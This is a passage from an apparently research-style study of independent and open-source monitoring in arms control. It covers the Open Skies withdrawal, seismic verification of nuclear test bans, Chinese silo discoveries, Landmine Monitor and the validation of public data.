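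The effect on demand for regulation depended on how many companies took part. A working-paper version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" in an industry had joined. The published abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that the effect was strongest when every company joined. In both versions, a programme with many holdouts reduced demand for regulation much less.

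Private action could also have the opposite effect. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether public support for a law falls or rises after companies adopt practices such as cage-free egg production. Support might fall because people think companies are already managing the problem.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show when private pressure helps the activists who apply it. In their model, activists can boycott a company, the company can restrain itself, and a government may or may not be ready to regulate. If no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which leaves activists better off and companies worse off. If a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, and private politics benefits them and harms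 the activists. Self-regulation in the model saves administrative costs but causes delay.

No world government exists to impose arms limits, so two rivals who are not negotiating resemble companies without an active regulator. Outside pressure on them does not displace a stronger rule, because none was coming. Under the model, there is more reason for concern when an agreement is already close, because a state might then offer modest openness in the hope of avoiding the inspections its rival was about to obtain.

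The comparison with companies is weak in other ways. A company that joins a voluntary programme does at least a little of what a law would require, so people who then ask for less regulation are responding to some restraint by the company. Counting a state's missile silos does not reduce their number. Companies also choose to join, often for political reasons, whereas a state monitored by outside analysts has not agreed to anything. And news of a hundred new silos is more likely to alarm voters than to reassure them.

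Public findings about weapons may be more like accusations that a company is misleading people about its environmental record. In a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* found that such accusations made people think self-regulation was less effective. This change in opinion runs counter to pre-emption, although it does not amount to demanding a law.

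Demonstrative verification resembles the company experiments more closely, because the state is restraining itself. A state might use it to satisfy foreign critics while conceding less than a treaty would require. The condition that nearly every company must join has a rough counterpart in monitoring, where people would have to believe that outsiders could see nearly everything that mattered. That is hard to believe about weapons kept indoors.

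### The Open Skies Treaty

In May 2020 an American official cited commercial satellite images as a reason for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military forces. According to PBS's *U.S. may rethink decision to exit surveillance treaty, Trump says*, Moscow initially rejected the idea, and President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in March 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It entered into force in 2002, and by October 2019 its 34 members had made 1,500 flights.

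The treaty was a cooperative measure intended to build confidence by letting countries see what their neighbours were doing. Leaving it meant giving up a source of agreed information but no limits on weapons, because the treaty set none.

SIPRI describes a system of yearly quotas in which the United States had 42 flights, Russia and Belarus shared another 42, and no other member had more than 12. A country without a suitable aircraft could join another member's flight. Members could not declare any site off limits, and they could restrict or change a flight only for safety or because of the weather.

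*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) describes how Open Skies flights worked. The observing country submitted its flight plan at least 24 hours in advance, and the host could raise concerns about safety or weather. Host representatives travelled on the plane. The members had approved the cameras and other equipment beforehand, and all of them could obtain the pictures. Having its own officers on board made it hard for Russia to dismiss a photograph as a forgery.

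### The case for leaving

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Pompeo blamed Russian violations and accused Russia of using its flights to help target infrastructure in the United States and Europe. On the same day, Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said technology had overtaken "wet film and antiquated aircraft". He said that anyone could "download commercial imagery today in a matter of seconds", and that this imagery met the treaty's original purpose of building confidence in Europe.

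Billingslea did not present commercial images as the main reason for withdrawal. In the interview in PBS's *U.S. points to Russian treaty violations as cause for American withdrawal*, he mentioned them last, after several complaints about Russian conduct. These included the alleged targeting and an attempt to use the treaty to win recognition for Russia's gains in Crimea and Georgia.

One dispute with Russia was about Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight crossed it back and forth and, by Russia's account, disrupted the region's only international airport. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States responded in 2016 by restricting Russian flights over its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and missile defence sites in Alaska. Russia claimed that other members could still photograph at least 77 per cent of Kaliningrad in one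 flight, while Russia could photograph only 2.7 per cent of Alaska.

Another dispute arose from a rule against flying within ten kilometres of a border with a non-member. Russia recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, and used the rule to keep flights away from its borders with them. Most other members regard both regions as part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty, so they did not accept that the rule applied.

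The disputes spread to practical arrangements. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Russia stopped offering overnight accommodation to American crews. But there were signs that the two sides could settle some differences. In February 2020 Russia allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight over Kaliningrad to exceed the 500-kilometre limit, and an American ambassador called it "very cooperative". Four Democratic senators pointed out that diplomacy had ended earlier Russian restrictions on flights over Chechnya.

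The American aircraft were also a problem, because they dated from the 1960s and the United States would soon have had to replace them to continue its flights. Commercial images may have strengthened the case against buying new ones, but a government that valued the treaty could have paid for them or joined its allies' flights.

### What allies and critics replied

Some allies could not easily replace the flights. SWP (2020), a German foreign policy institute, argued that national satellites were no substitute because only a few states had them. It thought independent observation was especially important for allies in tense regions. The Baltic states had no satellites comparable to America's and no aircraft of their own for treaty flights, but the treaty let them join other countries' missions.

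They could have bought commercial pictures, as Billingslea suggested, but these would not have had the same standing in a dispute with Russia. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, predicted that opponents would call commercial images "unofficial, doctored, biased". American officials could share their own satellite pictures, but they would first have to remove sensitive details and then deal with each ally's rules for handling the pictures.

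The US Defense Department seems to have expected that commercial imagery would not fully replace the Open Skies Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, the department promised to look for ways to give allies more imagery, to cover "any gaps" that the withdrawal left.

Critics also accused the administration of contradicting itself by claiming both that commercial images had made the flights obsolete and that Russia was using the flights to obtain valuable pictures of American infrastructure. Both claims could be true if Russia had poorer satellites and so gained more from the flights than the United States did. But Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's strategic weapons programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights gave Russia information "of only incremental value" beyond its other sources.

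The United States also seemed to find the flights useful. It had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russia had flown over it. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had helped the United States follow long features such as railway lines, which a satellite could not easily capture in one pass. The pictures improved American understanding of how Russia might move nuclear warheads. The United States also used them to preview sites it would inspect under other agreements, including New START.

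### Cause or justification?

The timing gives little reason to think that commercial satellite images caused the US exit from Open Skies. President Trump announced that he intended to leave in October 2019, according to SWP. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak*, cite a report that Pompeo and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had decided to withdraw by early April 2020. Companies had already been selling detailed images for years by then, and no sudden improvement explains why the administration acted when it did.

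The administration's wider attitude to treaties with Russia fits the timing better than Russia's breaches alone. The Kaliningrad limit was already several years old, and *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* notes that the State Department's list of violations went back to 2005. The administration had let the INF Treaty end only two months before Trump's announcement on Open Skies. Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, found no clear explanation of how leaving would serve American interests.

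Pompeo's offer is stronger evidence against commercial images as the cause. He said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. If images had made the flights pointless, Russian compliance would not have made them useful again. Most observers doubted that the offer was serious, but Pompeo still publicly treated Russian behaviour as the problem.

The other members could buy the same images, and many of them regretted the American decision and said they would keep flying. Unlike them, the United States had its own fleet of spy satellites. But it already had excellent satellites when it signed the treaty in 1992, so they cannot explain why it changed its mind, even though Dai's theory would predict that a state that can watch others cheaply would replace the treaty with its own national technical means.

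The argument about commercial images did not win over the treaty's supporters either. Many allies, members of Congress and former officials defended the treaty, whereas pre-emption would have led them to accept the images as good enough. President Biden's administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and it too blamed Russian violations.

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, complaining that the remaining members would not guarantee not to share pictures of Russian territory with the United States. The complaint may have been a pretext, but it makes sense only if the United States could still learn something from the flights.

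On this evidence, commercial images served mainly to justify a decision the administration had reached for other reasons. They may have made that decision easier by weakening the case for new aircraft and by letting officials claim that Europe would lose little. Billingslea cited public coverage as a reason to do without access, as the substitute hypothesis predicted ministers would. But citing coverage doesn't show that it caused the decision, and nothing suggests that the United States would have stayed if the images had not been for sale.

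## Has independent monitoring led to treaties before?

Commercial images gave Washington an argument for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, but in the dispute over banning nuclear tests, scientists outside government tried to rebut the claim that nobody could verify a ban. It helped that instruments in other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion. Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its monitoring network grew out of decades of seismology. How much independent scientists contributed to the treaty is less clear.

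### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a test ban for more than four years. They agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, which also produce seismic waves. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that when experts first met in Geneva in 1958, only one fully contained underground test had ever taken place, a Nevada explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). The only accepted way to identify an explosion was by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward, so every distant station should record an upward jolt, while an earthquake makes the ground drop at some of them. Background noise can hide that first movement when the signal is weak.

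Two American findings in 1959 added to the doubt. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a technique called decoupling, could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Later experiments with chemical explosives supported the idea but found a smaller effect.

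If instruments could not settle every case, inspectors would have to visit some sites. In 1961 the United States wanted twenty visits a year to the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The United States also wanted seven sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union would accept only three.

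Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, thought seismology could help close the gap over inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and ask for two more in the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. He also thought the black boxes added so little that Washington could do without them. But he admitted he did not know whether Khrushchev wanted a ban at all.

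Richards and Zavales think Congress would probably not have supported Kennedy on a full ban even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 the three powers settled for banning tests everywhere except underground. That treaty provided for no inspections and left each side to rely on its national technical means.

Romney's estimate later proved badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that roughly zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade. No ban followed, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years. Governments had also paid for most of the research, and the American programme alone had cost about $450 million by 1970.

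### A violation that came from the rocks

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Everyone could detect explosions that large, so the dispute moved to measuring them. American analysts took the magnitude of the P wave, the fastest seismic wave, and converted it into a yield. The conversion depends on the rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, cooler rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets it through. Richards and Zavales give these formulas for magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons:

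Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

By the second formula, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons. American scientists knew they had to correct for the difference. But van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that in 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction, the analyst would still estimate about 265 kilotons. The government's constants were secret, so this example shows only the rough size of the error.

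From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty in measuring Soviet tests, which they put at a factor of two. This meant 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not count on a low measurement. Yet Defense Department witnesses told Congress that, because of the uncertainty, a test measured at 150 might really be 300.

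Analysts could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining different types of wave. If the estimate from each type has an independent error of a factor of two, combining two types cuts the error to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three cuts it to about 1.5.

Otto Nuttli, an American seismologist, did something close to open-source monitoring. Using paper records from stations around the world, he suggested in 1986 that the Lg wave, which travels through the earth's crust, was a more reliable guide to the size of large Soviet tests than the P wave. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe how their Norwegian institute followed this up with digital records made about 4,000 kilometres from the test site. The institute found that P waves from the southern part of the site, where the suspicious tests had taken place, were too strong compared with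 the Lg waves. The United States had paid for the Norwegian instruments, but neither study needed Soviet consent.

In May 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. A month later, the director of the US arms control agency repeated the charge of a "likely" violation. The administration did not soften the charge until 1990. By then, outsiders had largely answered the technical question, but they could not make the government accept the answer.

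### The stations in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations around the main American and Soviet nuclear test sites. Cochran (1987), who conceived the project, says in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that its main aim was to show that verification need not prevent a test ban. He also wanted baseline data for designing a monitoring network. The two organisations signed an agreement within a week, and the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

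The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July 1986, and two more opened at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk. Rotating pairs of seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the University of Nevada ran them with colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth. They began with portable instruments on the surface and later put high-frequency seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

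The NRDC did not wait for Washington to negotiate, but it needed Moscow's approval. The Communist Party leadership approved the work in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), dated the day the first station opened. It also told its propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview and television coverage. The project was therefore closer to a privately run cooperative measure than to open-source monitoring. It also depended partly on Washington, because the Americans needed a US export licence for their instruments.

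Soviet consent had limits. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on shutting the stations down for each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and at first the stations were off about half the time. The Americans therefore could not record the explosions their government was complaining about, but they did receive advance notice of tests that the Soviet government had previously kept secret.

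They could still study the rock, because a seismic wave loses the same share of its strength whichever way it travels between two places. They could record American tests from Kazakhstan to learn how much energy the ground absorbed along the route, then use that to correct the estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran reported in April 1987 that early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The Reagan administration made the American half of the exchange difficult. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. They declined, and chose the sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and maps. The University of Nevada set up temporary instruments at the sites without them.

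In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off large chemical explosions near the Kazakh stations. Cochran (1989) counts three, while a later list by Sokolova has two, each of nine tons, or less than a hundredth of a kiloton. Three US congressmen watched one of the explosions, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the team would look for its signal at stations up to 390 miles away.

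The scientists knew the size, time and place of each blast, so they could use it to measure how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region. They also wanted to compare chemical explosions with nuclear tests and earthquakes. High frequencies mattered because a cavity muffles them less than low ones. Three seismologists had argued that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if the Soviets tested in cavities. Their argument assumed that Soviet rock carried high-frequency waves well, and the early Kazakh data were consistent with that.

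Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, conclude that the project proved seismologists could detect and locate underground explosions and estimate their size, and that this broke the deadlock in negotiations. Both are affiliated with the Moscow institute that took part in the project. Other work supports the claim about detection well, but the claim about the negotiations needs more evidence.

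### What followed, and who caused it

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in the summer of 1985, almost a year before the NRDC made its proposal, and had said that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. The scientists gave him a quick way to demonstrate a policy he already had, which is presumably why the party wanted television coverage.

The NRDC's monitoring project may have had more influence on Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, its first vote for a binding moratorium. The NRDC linked the vote to its project, saying that several moderate members saw the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Both countries kept testing. The Soviet Union set off at least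 21 nuclear explosions in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Blast Detonated by Soviets*.

In 1988 the two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans used CORRTEX, the device they had wanted the visiting seismologists to see. Its operators lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, estimated its yield at 140 kilotons.

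The two governments' wider interests did more than the NRDC to bring about the experiment. The administration chose CORRTEX, which Cochran had opposed. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow went along with Washington on testing because it wanted agreements on strategic and conventional weapons.

The private stations had a clearer influence on the 1990 verification protocols. Under a second agreement with the Academy, the NRDC began moving its stations to other parts of the Soviet Union in 1988. That April, the US Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, started a joint programme with the Soviets. The programme took over the work with US government money. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that the new protocols named three Soviet stations from which the United States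 could measure yields. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, had operated under the NRDC's agreement in 1988.

American negotiators had proposed a station at Obninsk in 1979 and Moscow had accepted, but Washington refused to send the equipment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The NRDC later installed working instruments, which the governments had not done. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty unanimously in September 1990, fourteen years after both sides had begun observing the limit.

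### Doubt as a political tool

Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials used technical doubts to put off a complete ban on nuclear tests. The CORRTEX method could not detect secret tests, because it requires drilling a hole beside the bomb. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear arms control policy, wrote in 1988 that the more time negotiators wasted on such methods, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a full ban.

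The administration's handling of data also suggests that officials did not want to reduce uncertainty about Soviet tests. The administration complained that seismologists had no measurements from inside the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a congressional proposal in 1987 for twelve government seismic stations there. It later refused to publish the yields of several Soviet tests, although Moscow had agreed to their release.

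Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the NRDC, the two organisations that ran the American side of the stations, so they had a stake in this account. Gaffney's statement carries more weight because he was on the other side of the argument. Some of the doubts were legitimate, since decoupling does work in principle.

Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban dispute from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons for artificial intelligence, summarises her central point: technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable views, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and therefore what counts as "adequate" verification. On this view, science could not settle whether three or seven inspections were enough.

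The threshold treaty is a good test of Gallagher's argument, because the limit stayed the same while the instruments improved. Nixon and Ford considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough, but Reagan's officials rejected it even though they could have had better measurements. Uppsala University (2026) also found that politics matters. It scored treaties on the intensity of their verification, and those covering greater risks scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics better explained the exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention's low score.

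Better outside monitoring can win over a government that sincerely doubts it could catch a cheater, but a government that dislikes a proposed limit can accept the new evidence and raise its standard of proof. This is a problem for the hypothesis that independent monitoring is a stepping stone to treaties.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

While the superpowers argued over yields, the Group of Scientific Experts was designing a worldwide seismic network. The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva had set up the group in July 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could pool seismic data. Its first report, in 1978, described a network of more than fifty stations sending data to international centres. Ringdal and colleagues, who took part, say this design became the basis of the system now in use.

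The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Scale | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Exchanging basic readings, such as arrival times |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Exchanging segments of the recorded signals, analysed at four centres |
| 1995–2000 | A network built for the purpose | Continuous data sent to a single centre |

The first trial showed that stations needed better and more standardised equipment. The second showed that one data centre would be better than four. Negotiators would have struggled to learn these things through talks alone.

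Politics also affected the group's work. Soviet delegates had been cautious until July 1986, when their ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings of seismic signals. The first NRDC station opened the same month, but Gorbachev's change of policy probably led to both. Chinese experts visited the Norwegian facilities that September, and Soviet experts followed in 1987.

The tests stopped for reasons that had little to do with seismology. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and a mass protest movement in Kazakhstan forced Moscow to wind down testing there. Gorbachev announced a new moratorium in October 1991, after the Soviet Union carried out its last test. France joined in 1992, and the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests the same year.

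According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the UN General Assembly unanimously backed negotiations in December 1993, and they began the following month under a mandate to take the group's work into account. By then, seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies the negotiators were considering, and Ringdal (1996) largely credits the group for this. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

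The group had worked for seventeen years before serious negotiations began, and the negotiations took less than three years. Its preparation probably saved time and shaped the monitoring network, but the end of the Cold War determined the treaty's timing. The group's history is also weak evidence about the effect of independent monitoring, because governments appointed its members and instructed it.

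### The ban in 2026

The test ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. It can take effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it.

The sensors work anyway, and they detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The full network is planned to have 337 facilities, which record seismic waves, detect sound in the air and sea, and sample for radioactive particles. The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of them by November 2021. Ringdal and colleagues note that the Vienna staff do not judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Member states do that, using the network's data and their own.

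A dispute over inspections helped block a full ban in 1963, and on-site inspections still cannot take place until the treaty is in force. A 51-member Executive Council would then decide on requests for them. A conference of the treaty's members would elect the council, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). Apart from North Korea's tests, no nuclear explosions are known to have taken place since 1998. Monitoring may have helped by making tests hard to hide, but the countries that stopped had other reasons too.

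### The Chinese silos

The discovery of missile silos in China in 2021 is a purer case of open-source monitoring, because the researchers did not ask China's permission. At the end of June, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute reported that about 120 silos were under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, with room for about 110 silos.

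Talks followed, but slowly. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss arms control, and the American side asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces. The meeting produced no limit on silos and no agreed count of them. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

The order of events fits the stepping-stone hypothesis, since public findings came before talks and the United States then asked for more information. But US intelligence probably already knew about the silos, and Washington had been urging China to join arms control talks before 2021. The published images gave both governments the same facts to discuss, but no reason for China to accept a limit while its arsenal was much smaller than America's.

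### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no inspection body. Members report each year on their stockpiles and mine clearance. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, set up Landmine Monitor in 1998 to check what governments were doing. Landmine Monitor has published yearly reports since 1999. Its researchers compare official declarations with press reports and information from people in the affected countries.

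Landmine Monitor began after governments had signed the Mine Ban Treaty, so it did not lead to the treaty. Before 1997, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had influence because it publicised what mines did to civilians and pressed governments to act. The case shows that outsiders can do much of the monitoring under a treaty, which replaces its verification provisions but not the treaty itself.

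Mines also suit this approach better than missiles do. A state gains little from a small hidden stock, and casualties and clearance work often reveal newly laid mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, so the campaign mostly monitored governments that had already decided to give mines up. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Better monitoring of their compliance would not have kept them in.

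### The findings that led nowhere

People remember the NRDC's stations partly because a test ban followed. The black boxes proposed in 1962 to monitor underground tests are less famous. Three American and three Soviet scientists suggested them at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting on disarmament, and the Soviet government took up the idea within months. Negotiators even exchanged data on background noise at possible sites, but the talks failed and the plan was dropped. Scientists from the two countries won Soviet support for monitoring in both cases, but only the NRDC project looks like a success.

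Other findings had even less effect. In October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test. Six stations in a new American worldwide network and one in Sweden recorded it. According to Richards and Zavales, someone apparently identified it as a nuclear explosion at the time. When the Soviet Union carried out another test four months later, press reports called it the first, and supporters of a ban praised its rapid detection. Few if any of them knew that stations had already recorded an earlier one. The 1961 recordings were good evidence for their side, but they had no effect on the talks.

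A fair history of independent monitoring would start with the findings, such as every undeclared weapons site that outside analysts published in a given decade, and record what governments did next. Most of these findings would probably turn out to have led only to a news story. A history that starts with treaties and looks back for scientists who helped will always find some, but it will miss the findings that led nowhere. The count would also have to include findings that a rival is keeping its word, like the early results from Kazakhstan, even though these successes attract less attention than accusations.

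## When do governments accept public findings as shared facts?

A public finding about a state's weapons becomes a shared fact only if that state and its rivals accept it. It becomes a baseline only if they write it into an agreement. Outside analysts have published accurate findings that negotiators never used.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Others can trace the picture or document to a known source, place and date | Someone forged or mislabelled it, or the seller withholds the original |
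| Interpretation | Analysts work out what it shows | A silo may hold a missile, a decoy or nothing |
| Independent repetition | People with other evidence reach the same answer | They all relied on the same picture or the same tip |
| Official response | The governments concerned confirm or correct it | The owner stays silent, or its rival turns the finding into an accusation |
| Entry into an agreed count | The owner signs a figure under shared definitions | No talks are under way, or the two sides define the object differently |

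The discovery of the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, came closer than most public findings to being accepted by governments as a shared fact. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was doing secret nuclear work there and described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research institute in Washington, published commercial satellite images and correctly concluded that the plant would enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014), a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, describes the case as an early success for public monitoring.

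The exiles hoped to replace Iran's government, which was a reason to doubt them, and they were wrong about the plant's purpose. The institute's images gave other people evidence they could check. But the institute might never have looked at Natanz without the exiles' announcement, so the two findings were only partly independent. Iran confirmed the plant's purpose in February 2003, when it showed the site to the head of the IAEA. Iran's existing safeguards agreement entitled the agency to ask questions. China did not confirm the findings about its silo fields in this way, because no agreement obliged it to respond.

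### Repetition and confirmation

The State Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, asked JASON how to validate open data well enough for treaty verification. They wanted evidence that would satisfy American policymakers and that they could share with other countries. Their seven questions covered where the data come from, how to detect deception, how to find a signal in noise, what standards to use, how to cooperate with other states, what to share publicly, and when a finding is good enough to act on. They also hoped for an outline of an automated validation tool.

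JASON concluded that the only reliable way to validate raw data is to confirm them from an independent source. One such source may be enough. Copies of the same post don't provide independent confirmation, however many there are, and software can produce them automatically.

Averaging N independent observations divides their random error by √N, so a hundred are ten times as accurate as one. JASON warned that errors shrink more slowly, or not at all, when the observers share them. The standard formula for the error of an average shows how much this matters:

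error = σ√[(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N]

Here σ is the error of a single observation and ρ is the correlation between any two observers' errors. If ρ is 0.25, a hundred observations are only about twice as accurate as one, and thousands more would barely help. Ten analysts who count silos in the same hazy picture face roughly the same limit.

When their errors are independent, many poor instruments can together match a good one. JASON estimated that it would take about 400 iPhone 5 motion sensors to detect a one-kiloton underground explosion from 370 kilometres away, which a single scientific seismometer could do.

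Background noise can help expose a forged seismic record. The ground is always vibrating slightly, and neighbouring stations record related vibrations, so a forger has to match what the other stations picked up. The background of a photograph may similarly show where or at what time of day it was taken, but checking it usually shows only that the picture is consistent with its caption, and a careful forger can make a fake consistent too.

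JASON did not address whether analysts interpret valid data correctly, which is where the exiles went wrong about Natanz. It thought open data were useful even without full validation, mainly for helping governments decide where to look. It could not rule out false alarms, and warned that a single one could do lasting damage to a treaty's credibility. Most of its examples came from outside arms control, and it recommended a full trial on something uncontroversial, such as environmental monitoring. The study is good evidence that outsiders can authenticate public data, but it did not test whether a hostile government would accept the result.

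### What public images can show about missiles

In their chapter of *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (Podvig, 2022), Podvig and Eveleth think satellite images can probably confirm that a silo or launch tube is empty, presumably once the owner has opened it. Images might also let analysts count the warheads on some missiles. Other properties are much harder to see. Another chapter calls it "extremely difficult" to tell a space-rocket programme from a ballistic missile programme without the owner's cooperation.

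The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was about range, which a photograph does not reveal. Washington kept most of its evidence secret, but Podvig and Eveleth report that it apparently showed Russia some images, probably bought from a company, of a test site. Russia used commercial images to make a point about the expansion of some American factories. Neither side persuaded the other. Podvig argues in the introduction that the two governments could have resolved the dispute if the INF Treaty had included a way to verify a cruise missile's range.

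Public images could help more if negotiators used them to judge what they could verify, as Vaynman suggested. National satellites can detect anything that commercial ones can, so two governments could agree to limit objects visible in commercial images without revealing how good their own satellites are. They could also use public images to settle ambiguities that arise later, which Podvig and Eveleth say governments have rarely done.

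In August 2019, independent researchers used commercial images to show that an Iranian satellite launch had failed. The United States then released a much sharper picture, apparently from one of its spy satellites. Podvig and Eveleth consider that disclosure unnecessary because officials could have pointed to the commercial images. No agreement prohibited the launch or the Chinese silos, so we can learn little from these cases about whether a state would accept public evidence that it had broken a treaty.

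Public analysis also makes it harder for a government to overlook or exaggerate a violation for political reasons. Podvig and Eveleth mostly welcome this check, but they point out that governments are accountable, at least in theory, while the motives of private analysts are harder to judge. Images and processing can be expensive, and some analysts use algorithms that others cannot inspect. Podvig and Eveleth expect peer review and more open methods to help, but not to remove the political pressure on analysts.

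### How inspectors use open information

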